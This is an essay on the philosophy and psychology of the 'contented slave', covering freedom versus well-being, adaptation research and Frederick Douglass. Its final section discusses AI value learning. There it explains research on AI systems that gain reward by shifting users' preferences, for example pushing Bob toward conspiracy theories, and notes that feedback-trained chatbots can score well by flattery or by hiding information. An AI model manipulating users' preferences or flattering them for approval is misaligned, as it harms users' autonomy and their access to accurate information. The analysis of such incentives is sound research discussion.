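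Capability theorists can also overvalue choice. If engineers bring clean water to a village, there is no reason to keep the polluted well open so that people can choose to drink from it. The slave's owner could argue that the city is like the polluted well. The comparison is poor, because city life suits some people, while polluted water has no advantage over clean water. The villagers would also presumably agree to close the well, whereas the owner alone decides that the slave won't live in the city.

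Richard Arneson makes a related argument against Sen. If letting people neglect themselves leaves more of them hungry or homeless, protecting that choice looks like a luxury. One could therefore try to guarantee that people's needs are met without guaranteeing that they can refuse. Suppose the law required the owner to feed and house the slave for life, and independent courts enforced it. The slave would have the security that the generous ruler's subjects lack, but he still couldn't leave.

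Pettit finds such an arrangement hard to imagine, because anyone with the power to stop people opting out can presumably also stop them getting the benefits. This is usually true, but a well-run prison is close to an exception. The guards can keep a prisoner in, but a court can make them feed him. Someone can therefore be at least partly secure without being free, and a theorist who thinks the slave needs more than secure meals has to value freedom separately.

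### What the experience machine leaves open

Robert Nozick used his experience machine to argue that people care about more than how their lives feel: "We want to do certain things". If he was right, a person's life can lack something without the person noticing, so a slave could be content and still be badly off.

The experience machine doesn't show that freedom is what the contented slave lacks. A person on the machine only seems to write a novel or have friends. The slave really grows his vegetables and knows the people he loves, so he already has what the machine leaves out. The person on the machine could also be largely free, if she chose to plug in, understood what it involved, and kept the power to leave.

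Some philosophers have made Nozick's experience machine more attractive by letting its users make genuine choices and meet one another in a shared virtual world. Many critics of hedonism still wouldn't plug in, so they must object at least partly to the unreality. To learn anything about freedom from the example, one would have to hold the unreality fixed and change who controls the machine. Two users might have identical experiences, for instance, but one could unplug whenever she liked, while the other could unplug only if a technician allowed it. Anyone who thinks the second user is worse off is making a judgement about freedom that Nozick's original example didn't test.

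Hedonists also have a reply to both cases. People get more pleasure from reading or playing games if they value these activities for their own sake, so their recoil from a machine that offers only the pleasure is unsurprising. People who hate the idea of having an owner have usually been safer than people who don't, because most owners are not kind. The recoil from the slave's life may be a useful habit that misleads people when an example stipulates a kind owner. This is a reason not to rest the whole case for freedom on the intuition, though it doesn't prove the intuition false.

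### Wronged but not worse off

A philosopher who distrusts that intuition can still condemn slavery. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen describes a woman, Natasha, who would like to go out for the evening. Authoritarian bosses order her to go out. She does what she would have done anyway, but Sen says that forcing her to do it violates the "process aspect" of her freedom. One could say the same about the slave. His owner's power over him may be an injustice or a form of disrespect even if it leaves his life as good as it would otherwise have been.

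People can wrong someone without making her worse off. If a stranger reads a woman's diary, tells nobody and puts it back where he found it, she may never know and nothing else in her life may change. On most accounts that base well-being on experience, she is no worse off, but she would still have a right to object.

This makes the theory of well-being much simpler. Well-being can still be pleasure or satisfied preferences, with no added condition about owners or husbands. On this view, the slave flourishes but should still be free. Philosophers can also reject slavery without settling what makes a life go well, just as they can hold demanding views about the good life and still oppose forcing them on anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications by itself.

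The drawback of treating freedom as a value apart from well-being is that a contented slave can't complain about how his own life has gone. He can say that his owner had no right to own him, but not that he would have been better off without an owner. A friend who cared only about the slave's good would have no reason to help him escape, and might even have a reason to talk him out of it if he would be happier on the estate.

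This also conflicts with welfarism, the view that well-being is ultimately all that matters morally. Suppose that if the slave were freed, he would be exactly as well off and his owner would lose a good gardener. Nobody gains and somebody loses, so a welfarist seems to have no reason to free him. A welfarist could answer that laws against slavery benefit people in general, since most slaves are miserable and courts can't tell which owners will stay kind. That is a strong argument for the laws, but it makes the case for freeing this man depend on what would happen to other people, when it seemed to be about him.

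What a freed slave is owed might help show whether his unfreedom harmed him or only wronged him. The woman with the diary might reasonably be satisfied with an apology, but few people would think an apology was enough for a man whose owner freed him at seventy. Part of the difference is that he is owed unpaid wages, and the view that he was only wronged can easily explain that part. But if his owner had already paid him well and people still felt that he had lost forty years, they would be treating his unfreedom as a loss to him.

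Stephen Darwall's account of well-being allows for that judgement. On his view, something contributes to a person's well-being if one ought to want it for her sake, insofar as one cares for her. A mother who knew that her son was content could still want him, for his sake, to have no owner. Her wish isn't obviously a demand for justice, though Darwall's account doesn't settle whether she *ought* to want this.

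The disagreement is clearer if we compare the slave with a man nobody controls. This man might be a gardener alone on a fertile island after a shipwreck. He has no boat and can't leave, but he loves his garden and wouldn't leave if he could. The slave could have the same garden and the same solitude, but with an owner who would stop him from leaving. If options are part of well-being, both men lack the same thing, and the owner makes no difference. If other people's power is what matters, only the slave lacks anything. Someone who holds this second view can say either that the owner's power makes the slave's life worse or that it only wrongs him, since the comparison fits both claims.

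## What psychological and survey evidence shows

Surveys might show how many real people resemble the contented slave and the simplified Nora, and so how many unfree people a government would overlook if it relied on measures of satisfaction. No survey can settle whether the slave and Nora flourish.

Researchers usually measure life satisfaction with one question, which the Happier Lives Institute gives as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?" People answer on a scale from 0 to 10, generally within half a minute. The question is popular partly because people can answer it by their own standards, but this also means Ruth could answer 10 in the year when only the library was still open to her.

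### Widows in Singur

In 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed health in Singur, near Calcutta. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen compared the answers of widows and widowers. Among the widowers, 48.5 percent said that they were ill or in "indifferent" health. Only 2.5 percent of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal.

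Nearly all of this gap comes from the answer "indifferent", which 45.6 percent of the widowers gave and none of the widows did. Between 2 and 3 percent of each group called themselves ill. People probably agreed fairly well about what being ill meant, but whether someone calls their health indifferent depends more on how healthy they expect to be. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect very little.

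That is plausible, but the figures alone don't show how healthy the widows were, or how they felt. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, distinguish having a sensation, noticing it, judging it to be bad, and saying so. A widow might have told the interviewer that she was well because she no longer noticed that she was tired, in which case she may have been content, or because she noticed but nobody wanted to hear her complain, in which case she was not. So the survey is good evidence that people's reports can hide deprivation, but much weaker evidence that deprived people are content.

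Sen later made a similar point about whole Indian states. According to *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017), people in Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal, Punjab and Andhra have consistently reported much more illness than the national average, while people in Bihar, Assam and several other northern states have reported far less. Yet people in Kerala live much longer than people in Bihar. Perhaps Keralans know more about illness and see more doctors, so they recognise more of what is wrong with them. But a population that lives longer also has more old people, who are actually ill more often, so greater awareness needn't explain the whole difference.

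If Indian widows once underreported illness, they don't seem to have kept doing so. In India's National Sample Survey of 2004, older widows reported illness at a rate 13 percent higher than older widowers did.

### What people get used to

Hedonic adaptation is the return to one's usual level of happiness after a good or bad event. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell, who introduced the phrase "hedonic treadmill" in 1971, thought that people get used to money and prestige much as they get used to a bright light. If people got used to slavery in the same way, many slaves would be contented.

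The best-known study of adaptation provides weaker evidence for it than its reputation suggests. *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) asked 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 other people to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00 and the comparison group 3.82, a small difference. The paralysed people averaged 2.96, which is higher than many readers would have guessed but clearly lower than the other two groups. The study had no measurements from before the accidents or lottery wins, so it couldn't show whether anyone had adapted.

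Panel studies question the same people year after year, so they can show whether life satisfaction recovers after a loss. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, Lucas (2007) followed 679 people in Germany for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 people in Britain for somewhat shorter periods. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. By contrast, other research using the German panel found that people mostly recover from losing a spouse, though it can take years.

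Critics of preference theories often say that poor people learn to want less. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used data on almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. People became less satisfied when they fell into poverty and showed little sign of getting used to it as long as they stayed poor. This is evidence against the idea that Elster's sour grapes are the normal response to hardship, and it fits Baber's view that most deprived people would still prefer something better.

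However, a panel study can only show how people adapt to deprivation if it began before they were deprived. The Germans who became poor could remember not being poor, but a slave born on the estate has no earlier life to compare with slavery. To study lifelong deprivation, researchers have to compare different people. For *Making the Best of a Bad Situation*, Biswas-Diener and Diener (2001) interviewed 83 slum dwellers, sex workers and homeless people in Calcutta. On average, they were slightly dissatisfied with their lives overall but satisfied with particular areas, such as family and friends. They were less satisfied than better-off people, but more satisfied than one might expect. The sample is small, but it suggests that people adapt to deprivation only partially.

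Even when someone's score recovers, it doesn't show how that happened. Klausen and colleagues find at least eight explanations of adaptation in the literature, including changed aspirations, new priorities, and norms of modesty or gratitude. They add that people can cope better, or that others can help by keeping unpleasant things away from them. Some researchers also suspect "mere relabeling". For example, suppose Ruth rates her life 8 before the caretaker locks any doors, 3 just afterwards and 8 again five years later. She may be content again and feel as good as she used to. Or she may still be discontented and feel much worse than she used to, but rate her life 8 because it is about as good as a life with two open doors can be.

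### Feeling free

None of these studies measured a loss of freedom. The evidence on freedom comes mostly from comparisons between countries, and it appears to show that free people are happier.

In *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness*, Inglehart and colleagues (2008) used representative national surveys from 1981 to 2007 and found that happiness rose in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data. They concluded that how much free choice a society allows has a major effect on happiness. But they measured free choice by asking people how much freedom and control they felt they had over their own lives. The contented slave, who plans his own planting and spends his days as he likes, might give quite a high answer.

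*What Is More Important for National Well-Being* (Fischer and Boer, 2011) combined studies of 420,599 people in 63 countries, covering nearly four decades. It used a country's individualism to stand in for autonomy, rather than asking people how free they felt. It also measured distress instead of satisfaction, using standard questionnaires on general health, burnout and anxiety. This matters here because a person who has talked herself into liking her life might still sleep badly. People in more individualistic countries reported less distress, and individualism predicted this more consistently than wealth did. Wealth may reduce distress only by making a society more individualistic.

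A one-page summary by Victoria University of Wellington, *What makes people happy*, concludes from this that providing people with more autonomy reduces anxiety, stress and depression. The study can't show that because it didn't give anyone more autonomy, and individualistic countries differ from others in many ways. Medical Xpress' *Money can't buy happiness* (2011) also reports an exception to the pattern. In some of the most individualistic countries, such as the United States, greater independence from family seems to go with more stress. Individualism also describes a country's culture, so it can't be used to identify which inhabitants have a husband or an employer with unchecked power over them.

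The most recent figures are in the World Happiness Report. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, use the Gallup World Poll, which asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. They explain the average answers of 155 countries between 2005 and 2025 by six factors. One of these is the share *F* of people who are satisfied with their "freedom to choose what you do with your life". Holding income, health, social support, generosity and corruption constant, they estimate:

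average ladder score = 1.546 × *F* + the contributions of the other factors

When the share of people satisfied with their freedom is 10 percentage points higher, people's average evaluation of their lives is about 0.15 points higher. This difference falls by about half when the researchers also account for how often people laughed, enjoyed themselves or did something interesting the day before. They infer that freedom raises people's evaluations of their lives largely by improving their mood.

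Helliwell and colleagues tested whether cheerful people inflate the link between reported freedom and ladder scores by answering every question positively. They split each country's respondents at random and used one half's answers about freedom to predict the other half's ladder scores. The estimates shrank by less than 6 percent. This method accounts for differences in individual temperament, but not for anything that pushes a whole country's answers in the same direction, such as fear of the authorities or a custom of not complaining.

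The larger difficulty is that *F* counts people who are *satisfied* with their freedom. As with Berlin's first definition of freedom, people can score higher just by wanting less. If the caretaker asked Ruth whether she was satisfied with her freedom to choose what she did, she would have said no just after he locked three doors and yes in year ten, when he had locked four. Nora would say yes every year. A correlation between *F* and the ladder is a correlation between two kinds of satisfaction. (It isn't even a very strong one: World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* gives 0.52 for 156 nations between 2005 and 2019, so either average accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in the other.)

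Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026) finds that felt freedom is only loosely associated with actual freedom, as measured by the scores that Freedom House, an American organisation, gives countries for political rights and civil liberties. In 2025 more than 90 percent of people in Cambodia, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were satisfied with their freedom, although Freedom House gives all four countries very low scores. In Greece, which it scores highly, 48 percent were satisfied. On these figures, the equation above would give Bahrain at least 0.65 more points than Greece for freedom.

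The two measures have also moved in opposite directions. The median share of satisfied people rose from 71 percent in 2006 to 82 percent in 2025, while Freedom House recorded a steady decline in political rights and civil liberties. Satisfaction fell, however, by 16 points in the United States and 13 in the United Kingdom.

Some of these millions of people may be contented but unfree. But Gallup points out that it asks about daily life, whereas Freedom House assesses institutions. A shopkeeper in Hanoi may decide for himself where to live, whom to marry and what to sell, and have those choices in mind when he answers. People in repressive countries may also be afraid to say they are dissatisfied. Satisfaction with freedom is also closely related to how people feel about their household finances, which may help explain the Greek figure.

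Freedom House's scores aren't an ideal measure either, because a wife whose husband could forbid her anything may live in a country that scores very well. So these data include no count of people in Nora's position, but they do show that one can't find unfree people by asking who feels unfree.

Some people under severe restrictions are not content. The average ladder score in Afghanistan is 1.45, the lowest of any country in the latest report, and the average for Afghan women is 1.26. War and poverty could account for much of these low scores, but few of these women appear to have adapted to their situation.

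### Autonomy as psychologists measure it

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed self-determination theory, argue that everyone has three psychological needs: to feel effective (competence), to feel close to other people (relatedness), and to act willingly, for reasons they endorse (autonomy). They also argue that people who lack any of these do worse, even if they don't want what they lack.

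Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, tested this last part. They first questioned 685 adolescents in Belgium and China, with an average age of 17, and asked how important each need was to them. In a second study they questioned 1,051 people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, with an average age of 20, and asked how much they *wanted* each need met. The logic of the test fits in one line. Let *W* be a person's well-being, *S* how far they feel autonomous, and *D* how strongly they desire autonomy:

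*W* = *a* + *bS* + *cD* + *d*(*S* × *D*)

An extra unit of felt autonomy is then associated with a change of *b* + *dD* in well-being. If autonomy helped only the people who wanted it, *d* would be positive, and the benefit would be close to zero for anyone who hardly wanted it. Chen and colleagues found no such effect for desire in the four-country study or for stated importance in the earlier one. The benefits were also about the same in all four countries.

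This result is a problem for preference theorists who think autonomy is good only for people who want it. It isn't conclusive, because a study can miss a difference that exists, and a sample of young people may include very few who are indifferent to autonomy. The study also can't show whether feeling in charge of their lives makes people feel good or feeling good makes them feel more in charge.

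Later meta-analyses support the general link. *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* combines 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, with 12,906 participants, and finds a correlation of 0.46 between autonomy and well-being. That is fairly strong for psychology, though it leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. *A Review of Self-Determination Theory's Basic Psychological Needs at Work* (Van den Broeck et al., 2016) pools 99 studies of people at work and finds that meeting each of the three needs was associated with greater well-being. Employees are useful to study because they all have a boss, yet some feel much more autonomous than others.

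But that is also why the theory doesn't explain what the contented slave lacks. Researchers measure autonomy by asking people whether they agree that they feel a sense of choice and that their decisions reflect what they really want. The slave could agree with both, and self-determination theory would then predict that he is doing well. The findings suggest that an owner who constantly ordered him about would make him unhappy, whatever he said he wanted, but not that he suffers from power his owner never uses.

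### Accepting an unequal system

A woman who believes her husband should be in charge may be happier for believing it. In their system justification theory, John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994 that people are motivated to see their society as fair, even when it treats them badly.

*Why Are Conservatives Happier Than Liberals?* (Napier and Jost, 2008) used nationally representative surveys from the United States and nine other countries. Conservatives reported being happier than liberals, and their greater willingness to rationalise inequality statistically accounted for part of the difference. In the United States, the gap grew between 1974 and 2004 as incomes became more unequal. Napier and Jost suggested that conservatives' ideology made inequality less unpleasant for them.

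If they are right, contentment can depend on not seeing an injustice. But conservatives as a group aren't the people whom inequality hurts most, and a wealthy man who believes that the poor deserve to be poor is not in the contented slave's position. The theory applies to the slave only if it is true of people at the bottom. Some of its proponents had claimed that such people defend the system *more* than anyone else, because they have more discomfort to explain away.

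That claim has not held up well. *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* (Brandt, 2013) tested it on American surveys and the World Values Survey, with a total of 151,794 respondents. In most of the tests, people of low status trusted the system about as much as people of high status, or less. Some disadvantaged people defend the arrangements they live under, but disadvantaged people don't seem more inclined to do so than advantaged people.

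The evidence is somewhat stronger for a link between accepting the system and feeling better. Vargas-Salfate and colleagues (2018), in *System Justification Enhances Well-Being*, followed 5,901 people in 18 countries and found that those who endorsed the system more at the start later reported higher life satisfaction and less anxiety and depression. But Wojcik and colleagues (2015), in *Conservatives Report, but Liberals Display, Greater Happiness*, traced conservatives' higher self-reported happiness to their tendency to describe themselves favourably. When they examined how people spoke and smiled, liberals looked slightly happier. The finding that started this discussion may therefore partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

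### What slaves told strangers

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, explained why slaves' reports of contentment could not be trusted. His *Narrative* (1845) describes Colonel Lloyd, who owned too many people to know them all by sight. When Lloyd met one of his slaves on the road and asked whether the colonel treated him well, the man didn't recognise him and said no. A few weeks later Lloyd sold the man to a Georgia trader for finding fault with his master, separating him from his family and friends. Douglass says this is why slaves, when asked about their condition, almost always said that they were contented and their masters kind. Some owners sent spies among their slaves to find out what they thought.

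Douglass was astonished to meet northerners who took slaves' singing as a sign of happiness, because he remembered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Between Christmas and New Year, owners gave slaves a holiday and encouraged them to get drunk, sometimes by betting on who could drink the most. Douglass thought the holidays served as a safety valve for discontent, and the drinking was meant to disgust slaves with freedom by showing them only its abuse.

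An owner could therefore make slaves seem content by punishing honesty, and make them somewhat more content by controlling what they knew. When Douglass was a boy in Baltimore, his master, Hugh Auld, forbade his wife to go on teaching him to read, saying it would make him discontented. Douglass agreed that it did, and later wrote that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". Reading had given him arguments against slavery but no way out of it, and he sometimes envied the slaves who couldn't read.

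We can't learn from one man's testimony how many slaves were content, and Douglass was writing to persuade people to abolish slavery. But he had been a slave himself, and his account of slaves being sold for speaking candidly is a good reason to discount any cheerful answer a slave gave to a stranger. He also denied that kind treatment would have made slaves content to remain slaves. In *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855) he says that a slave with a bad master hopes for a good one, but "give him a good master, and he wishes to become his own master". If that was usually true, the well-fed, well-educated slave with a kind owner, whom philosophers often use as an example, would have been one of the people most likely to run away from an actual estate.

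## How value-learning objectives define human values

Colonel Lloyd could have asked his slaves what they wanted or watched what they did, but his power over them made both kinds of evidence unreliable. Engineers who want an AI system to act on people's values also have to rely on what people say and do. In value learning, they infer what the system should aim at from people's choices or ratings. They express this aim as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action, and train the system to maximize the total.

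An AI system built on the idea that well-being is satisfaction could change people's lives a great deal, because one way to satisfy people is to alter what they want. A philosopher who holds the same idea may be wrong about the contented slave, but the mistake doesn't change the slave's life.

### Inferring values from choices

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that most research on aligning AI with human values treats preferences as an adequate stand-in for values. It also assumes that people act, more or less, to satisfy their preferences. The most common model allows for mistakes by making better options more probable, but not certain:

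P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × E[U(*c*)])

Here P(*c*) is the probability that someone makes choice *c*, and E[U(*c*)] is its expected utility. β measures how reliably they choose well. If β is zero, they choose at random, and as β rises, they come closer to always picking the best option. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality, after a formula from physics.

Suppose that, before the caretaker locked any doors, Ruth went out to the street on 88 days out of 100 and to the library on the other 12. If *d* is how much more she values the street, the model implies that 88/12 = exp(β × *d*), so β × *d* is about 2. If β is 1, *d* is 2, but if β is 4, *d* is only 0.5. It's impossible to tell from her choices alone whether she has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or a weak one and chooses carefully. It's even possible that β is negative and she usually chooses the option she likes less. Tan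 and colleagues cite a proof that favouring simpler explanations doesn't exclude this possibility either. Researchers sensibly assume that β is positive, but they can't infer this from the choices themselves.

The model also compares only the options a person has. Once the caretaker locks the street door, Ruth never goes out, although she wants to. If the engineers know about the lock, they learn nothing from her choices about how much she values going out. If they don't know, the model will lead them to conclude that she can't stand the street.

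The main methods of value learning use different evidence:

- In inverse reinforcement learning, the evidence is what people do over time. The system searches for a reward function that would make their behaviour roughly the best way to earn reward.
- In an assistance game, an idea associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a person and a machine both aim to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine treats whatever the person does as a clue, including an attempt to switch it off.
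- In training on human feedback, people compare or rate a chatbot's answers. Engineers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgements, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly.

A machine in an assistance game has a reason to ask people what they want, which makes it better than a slave owner who is sure he already knows what his slaves want. But if a contented slave really prefers to stay on the estate, a machine that learned his reward function perfectly would help him stay there.

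All three methods can mistake people's errors for their goals, because the errors aren't random. Tan and colleagues point out that people respond to how a question is framed, care more about losses than gains, and rely on rules of thumb. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of a weak chess player whom a system might take to be trying to lose. They define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would produce from that person at that time. That function may therefore include the person's moods, false beliefs and bad habits as well as their preferences. It is closer to what Heathwood calls wanting in the merely behavioural sense than to being genuinely attracted to something.

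Some researchers try to correct for known biases, much as informed-preference theorists would recommend. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone has a general method for doing this.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Even a perfect method would learn only what someone wants at the time, and an AI system may change what they want later. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant has learned that soothing her health worries makes her more satisfied than nagging her, it may have helped change her mind.

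Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases by extending a standard model called a Markov decision process. It specifies the situations a system could be in, the actions it could take, the probability of each result, and the reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon. Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states the person could be in, written θ, and give each state its own reward function. Each function scores everything the system might do, including actions it takes while the person is in a different state.

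In the main example, Bob can be in one of two states. In his natural state, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he somehow becomes a conspiracy theorist. In his influenced state, he wants the system to always show him conspiracy theories. Each time the system shows him some, he enters or stays in the influenced state, and when it does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

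Natural Bob scores an act of influence at −100 and doing nothing at +10, while influenced Bob scores them at +100 and −100. The scores for doing nothing come from the paper's appendix, where they are given for an example described as mathematically identical. Suppose the system starts with natural Bob and earns whatever score he gives each action at the time. Over *H* steps, always doing nothing earns 10*H*. Always influencing him earns −100 on the first step and +100 on each of the other *H* − 1 steps, for a total of 100*H* − 200.

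| Steps | Always influence Bob | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From the third step on, influencing Bob yields more reward than not influencing him. The system is penalized once for overriding his objection, then rewarded for his approval after he stops objecting. It has become something like Zinke's preference adjustment machine, although it was designed only to please him.

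Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence when every best policy under it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Nobody has to intend the change. They also prove that, in simple settings where a person's preferences can change once and can't change back, every best policy will influence the person if doing so leads to a higher average score in the long run and the horizon is long enough.

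Making the system plan only a step or two ahead would protect natural Bob from this, but it wouldn't stop clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly to get rid of clickbait. Even a system that plans only a step or two ahead can end up behaving like a long-term planner if engineers score each recommendation by how long the user then stays on the site and keep retraining the system on the results.

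A defender of actual preferences who says that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, since 800 is more than 100, must assume that natural Bob and influenced Bob use the same scale. If natural Bob knew how the system would use his answers, he would have a reason to score influence at −10,000, and influenced Bob would then have a reason to raise his own score. Carroll and colleagues see no natural limit to this escalation.

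The defender has more trouble with another of their examples. In her ordinary state, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In her influenced state, she scores everything 20 points higher, so being left alone gets 25 and being influenced gets 20. Over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50. Influencing her nine times and then stopping earns 0, then 20 eight times, then 25, for a total of 185. A system that maximizes the total will therefore influence her, although she would rather be left alone in both states. A hedonist might approve if the scores measured pleasure, as the Controllers in *Brave New World* approve of soma, but it is harder to defend this as giving her what she prefers.

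### Eight ways to decide whose evaluation counts

If adding up the scores people give at each moment leads to this result, perhaps a system should instead use scores from another time, or the scores a person's better self would give. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including two that they propose.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What happens to Bob | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
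| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system influences him if it has at least three steps | It rewards turning people into easier ones to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | The system influences him | It ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The system leaves natural Bob alone but keeps influencing a Bob who starts out influenced | It locks people into their old preferences, and can make their later selves miserable |
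| Natural shifts reward | That of the selves the person would have had without the system | The system leaves him alone | It can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but their preferences must develop as they would have anyway | The system leaves him alone | It rules out good influence, and often almost everything else |
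| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | The system leaves natural Bob alone but influences influenced Bob | It allows clickbait and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one self whose judgement the designers consider correct | The result depends on which Bob they choose | Someone has to choose, and the system may still lead people away from that self |
| ParetoUD | That of every self the person could become, each with a veto | The system leaves him alone | It often permits only inaction |

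Final reward is attractive because people often judge things better afterwards. A patient may hate physiotherapy and later be glad of it. But a system scored only on a person's final judgement has an incentive to influence that judgement. Even with a single step, influencing Bob earns a reward of 100 as judged by the person he becomes, while leaving him alone earns 10. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective, because people judge an answer after they have read it. A chatbot can then score well by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

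Initial reward avoids that by using only the preferences the person had before the system arrived, so it protects natural Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers learn his preferences, the best policy under this objective keeps him one, and would make him one again if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and point out that asking him again every year wouldn't necessarily help, since by then he would give the same answer. A slave born on the estate would face the same problem if a system learned his preferences there.

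Their example of Derek, adapted from Parfit, shows that maximising initial reward can also change people. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. A system that maximises his initial reward motivates him to write and keeps him writing, even though he now scores every day at −10.

The natural shifts objective uses as its standard how a person would have developed without the system. This makes sense for Bob, whom nobody else is trying to influence. But without the system, Ruth would still have had a caretaker who locked her doors, and by year ten she would have wanted only the library. The slave would still have developed under his owner's influence. An engineer could instead ask how they would have developed without the caretaker or the owner, but he would first need a reason to treat those people's influence differently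 from a parent's or a teacher's.

Designers who think they know which of a person's possible selves judges best can use the privileged reward. Carroll and colleagues include Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, in this category. Yudkowsky wanted a powerful AI to act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish to be. He meant humanity collectively, but applied to one person, the idea resembles the informed-preference theories. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could get a real person into such an ideal state to ask them. Choosing the right self would also leave some problems unsolved, because the assistant that turned Derek into an unhappy poet was maximising a single self's reward function too.

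ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, avoids choosing between the selves a person could become by requiring that every one of them like a policy at least as much as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both would think that staying stuck was the worst option, so the system may encourage either career.

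Natural Bob vetoes any influence, so the only policy he accepts is to do nothing. This is reassuring in Bob's case, but the veto also protects whatever situation people are already in. If the slave objects to freedom now, his present self can veto any help to leave, even if he would be glad of his freedom once he had it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if every action a system could take would be unacceptable to some self, its designers might ask whether to build it at all. That is good advice for someone making a recommender system, but it doesn't help the slave.

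### The same numbers for a personal trainer

An appendix example about Diana includes the numbers missing from Bob's example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge gets her moving, and once she has energy, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. She then also approves of nudges at times when she is tired and doesn't want them.

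These are Bob's numbers exactly, with the same actions and the same changes of state. But many people who would want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. Suppose they are right about both. Carroll and colleagues point out that no single objective of the kind they study can then give the right answer in both cases, since it has only the numbers to go on and the numbers are the same. (They add that nudging Diana may be paternalistic, and that someone could reasonably want the trainer to leave her alone.)

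The same holds for education and conditioning. Bob's numbers could describe a slave who doesn't want to hear about life elsewhere but would be glad to know once a visitor had told him. They could also describe a free man who doesn't want to live on the estate but would love it once the owner had conditioned him. Real-time reward favours both the visitor's talks and the owner's conditioning, and ParetoUD forbids both. An objective that favoured the talks and forbade the conditioning would need more information about them than how each man scores them before and after.

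One reply is to add more to the model, such as whether the system told Bob the truth, whether he could have stopped listening, and whether he had agreed to let it try to persuade him. The cases would then differ mathematically, so an objective could score them differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on what the model leaves out, but think it would be very hard to include everything relevant. They also mention preferences about one's own preferences, which their model can't express directly, though a system might change those preferences first, as Zinke's machine shows.

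The argument doesn't show that a richer objective must fail, so the reply is right on that point. But an engineer who adds truthfulness, consent or the power to stop to the objective is also adding a view about which influences leave a person free, and he can't derive that view from Bob's scores.

This is a formal result. Carroll and colleagues invented the people and numbers in their examples, and they assumed that the system starts with full information about every reward function and how each one changes. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often real systems fail in these ways.

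The model also covers only the part of contented unfreedom in which someone shapes what a person wants. Suppose an AI system controlled all of Nora's money but always let her spend it as she liked and never influenced her tastes. None of the eight objectives would penalize the system for having this power, unless one of the selves whose evaluation matters minded it.

Later work has tried to say which changes in people's preferences are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably help form people's preferences, so designers should govern how those preferences develop as well as satisfy them. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, which can conflict and change at different speeds. They want changes in preferences to be coherent, grounded in accurate beliefs, protected from manipulation, empowering,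 and acceptable to the person on reflection.

A standard like this could distinguish the visitor's talks from the owner's conditioning if the owner used lies or pressure. The distinction would be harder to draw if the owner was honest and the slave, on reflection, was glad of the result. Tan and colleagues go further and propose replacing preferences as the aim of AI systems.

### Whether people rate flattery highly

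Researchers have begun to study whether people approve of AI systems that flatter them or take over their decisions. If they do, training these systems on that approval will tend to encourage both behaviours. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it favours agreement or flattery over accuracy.

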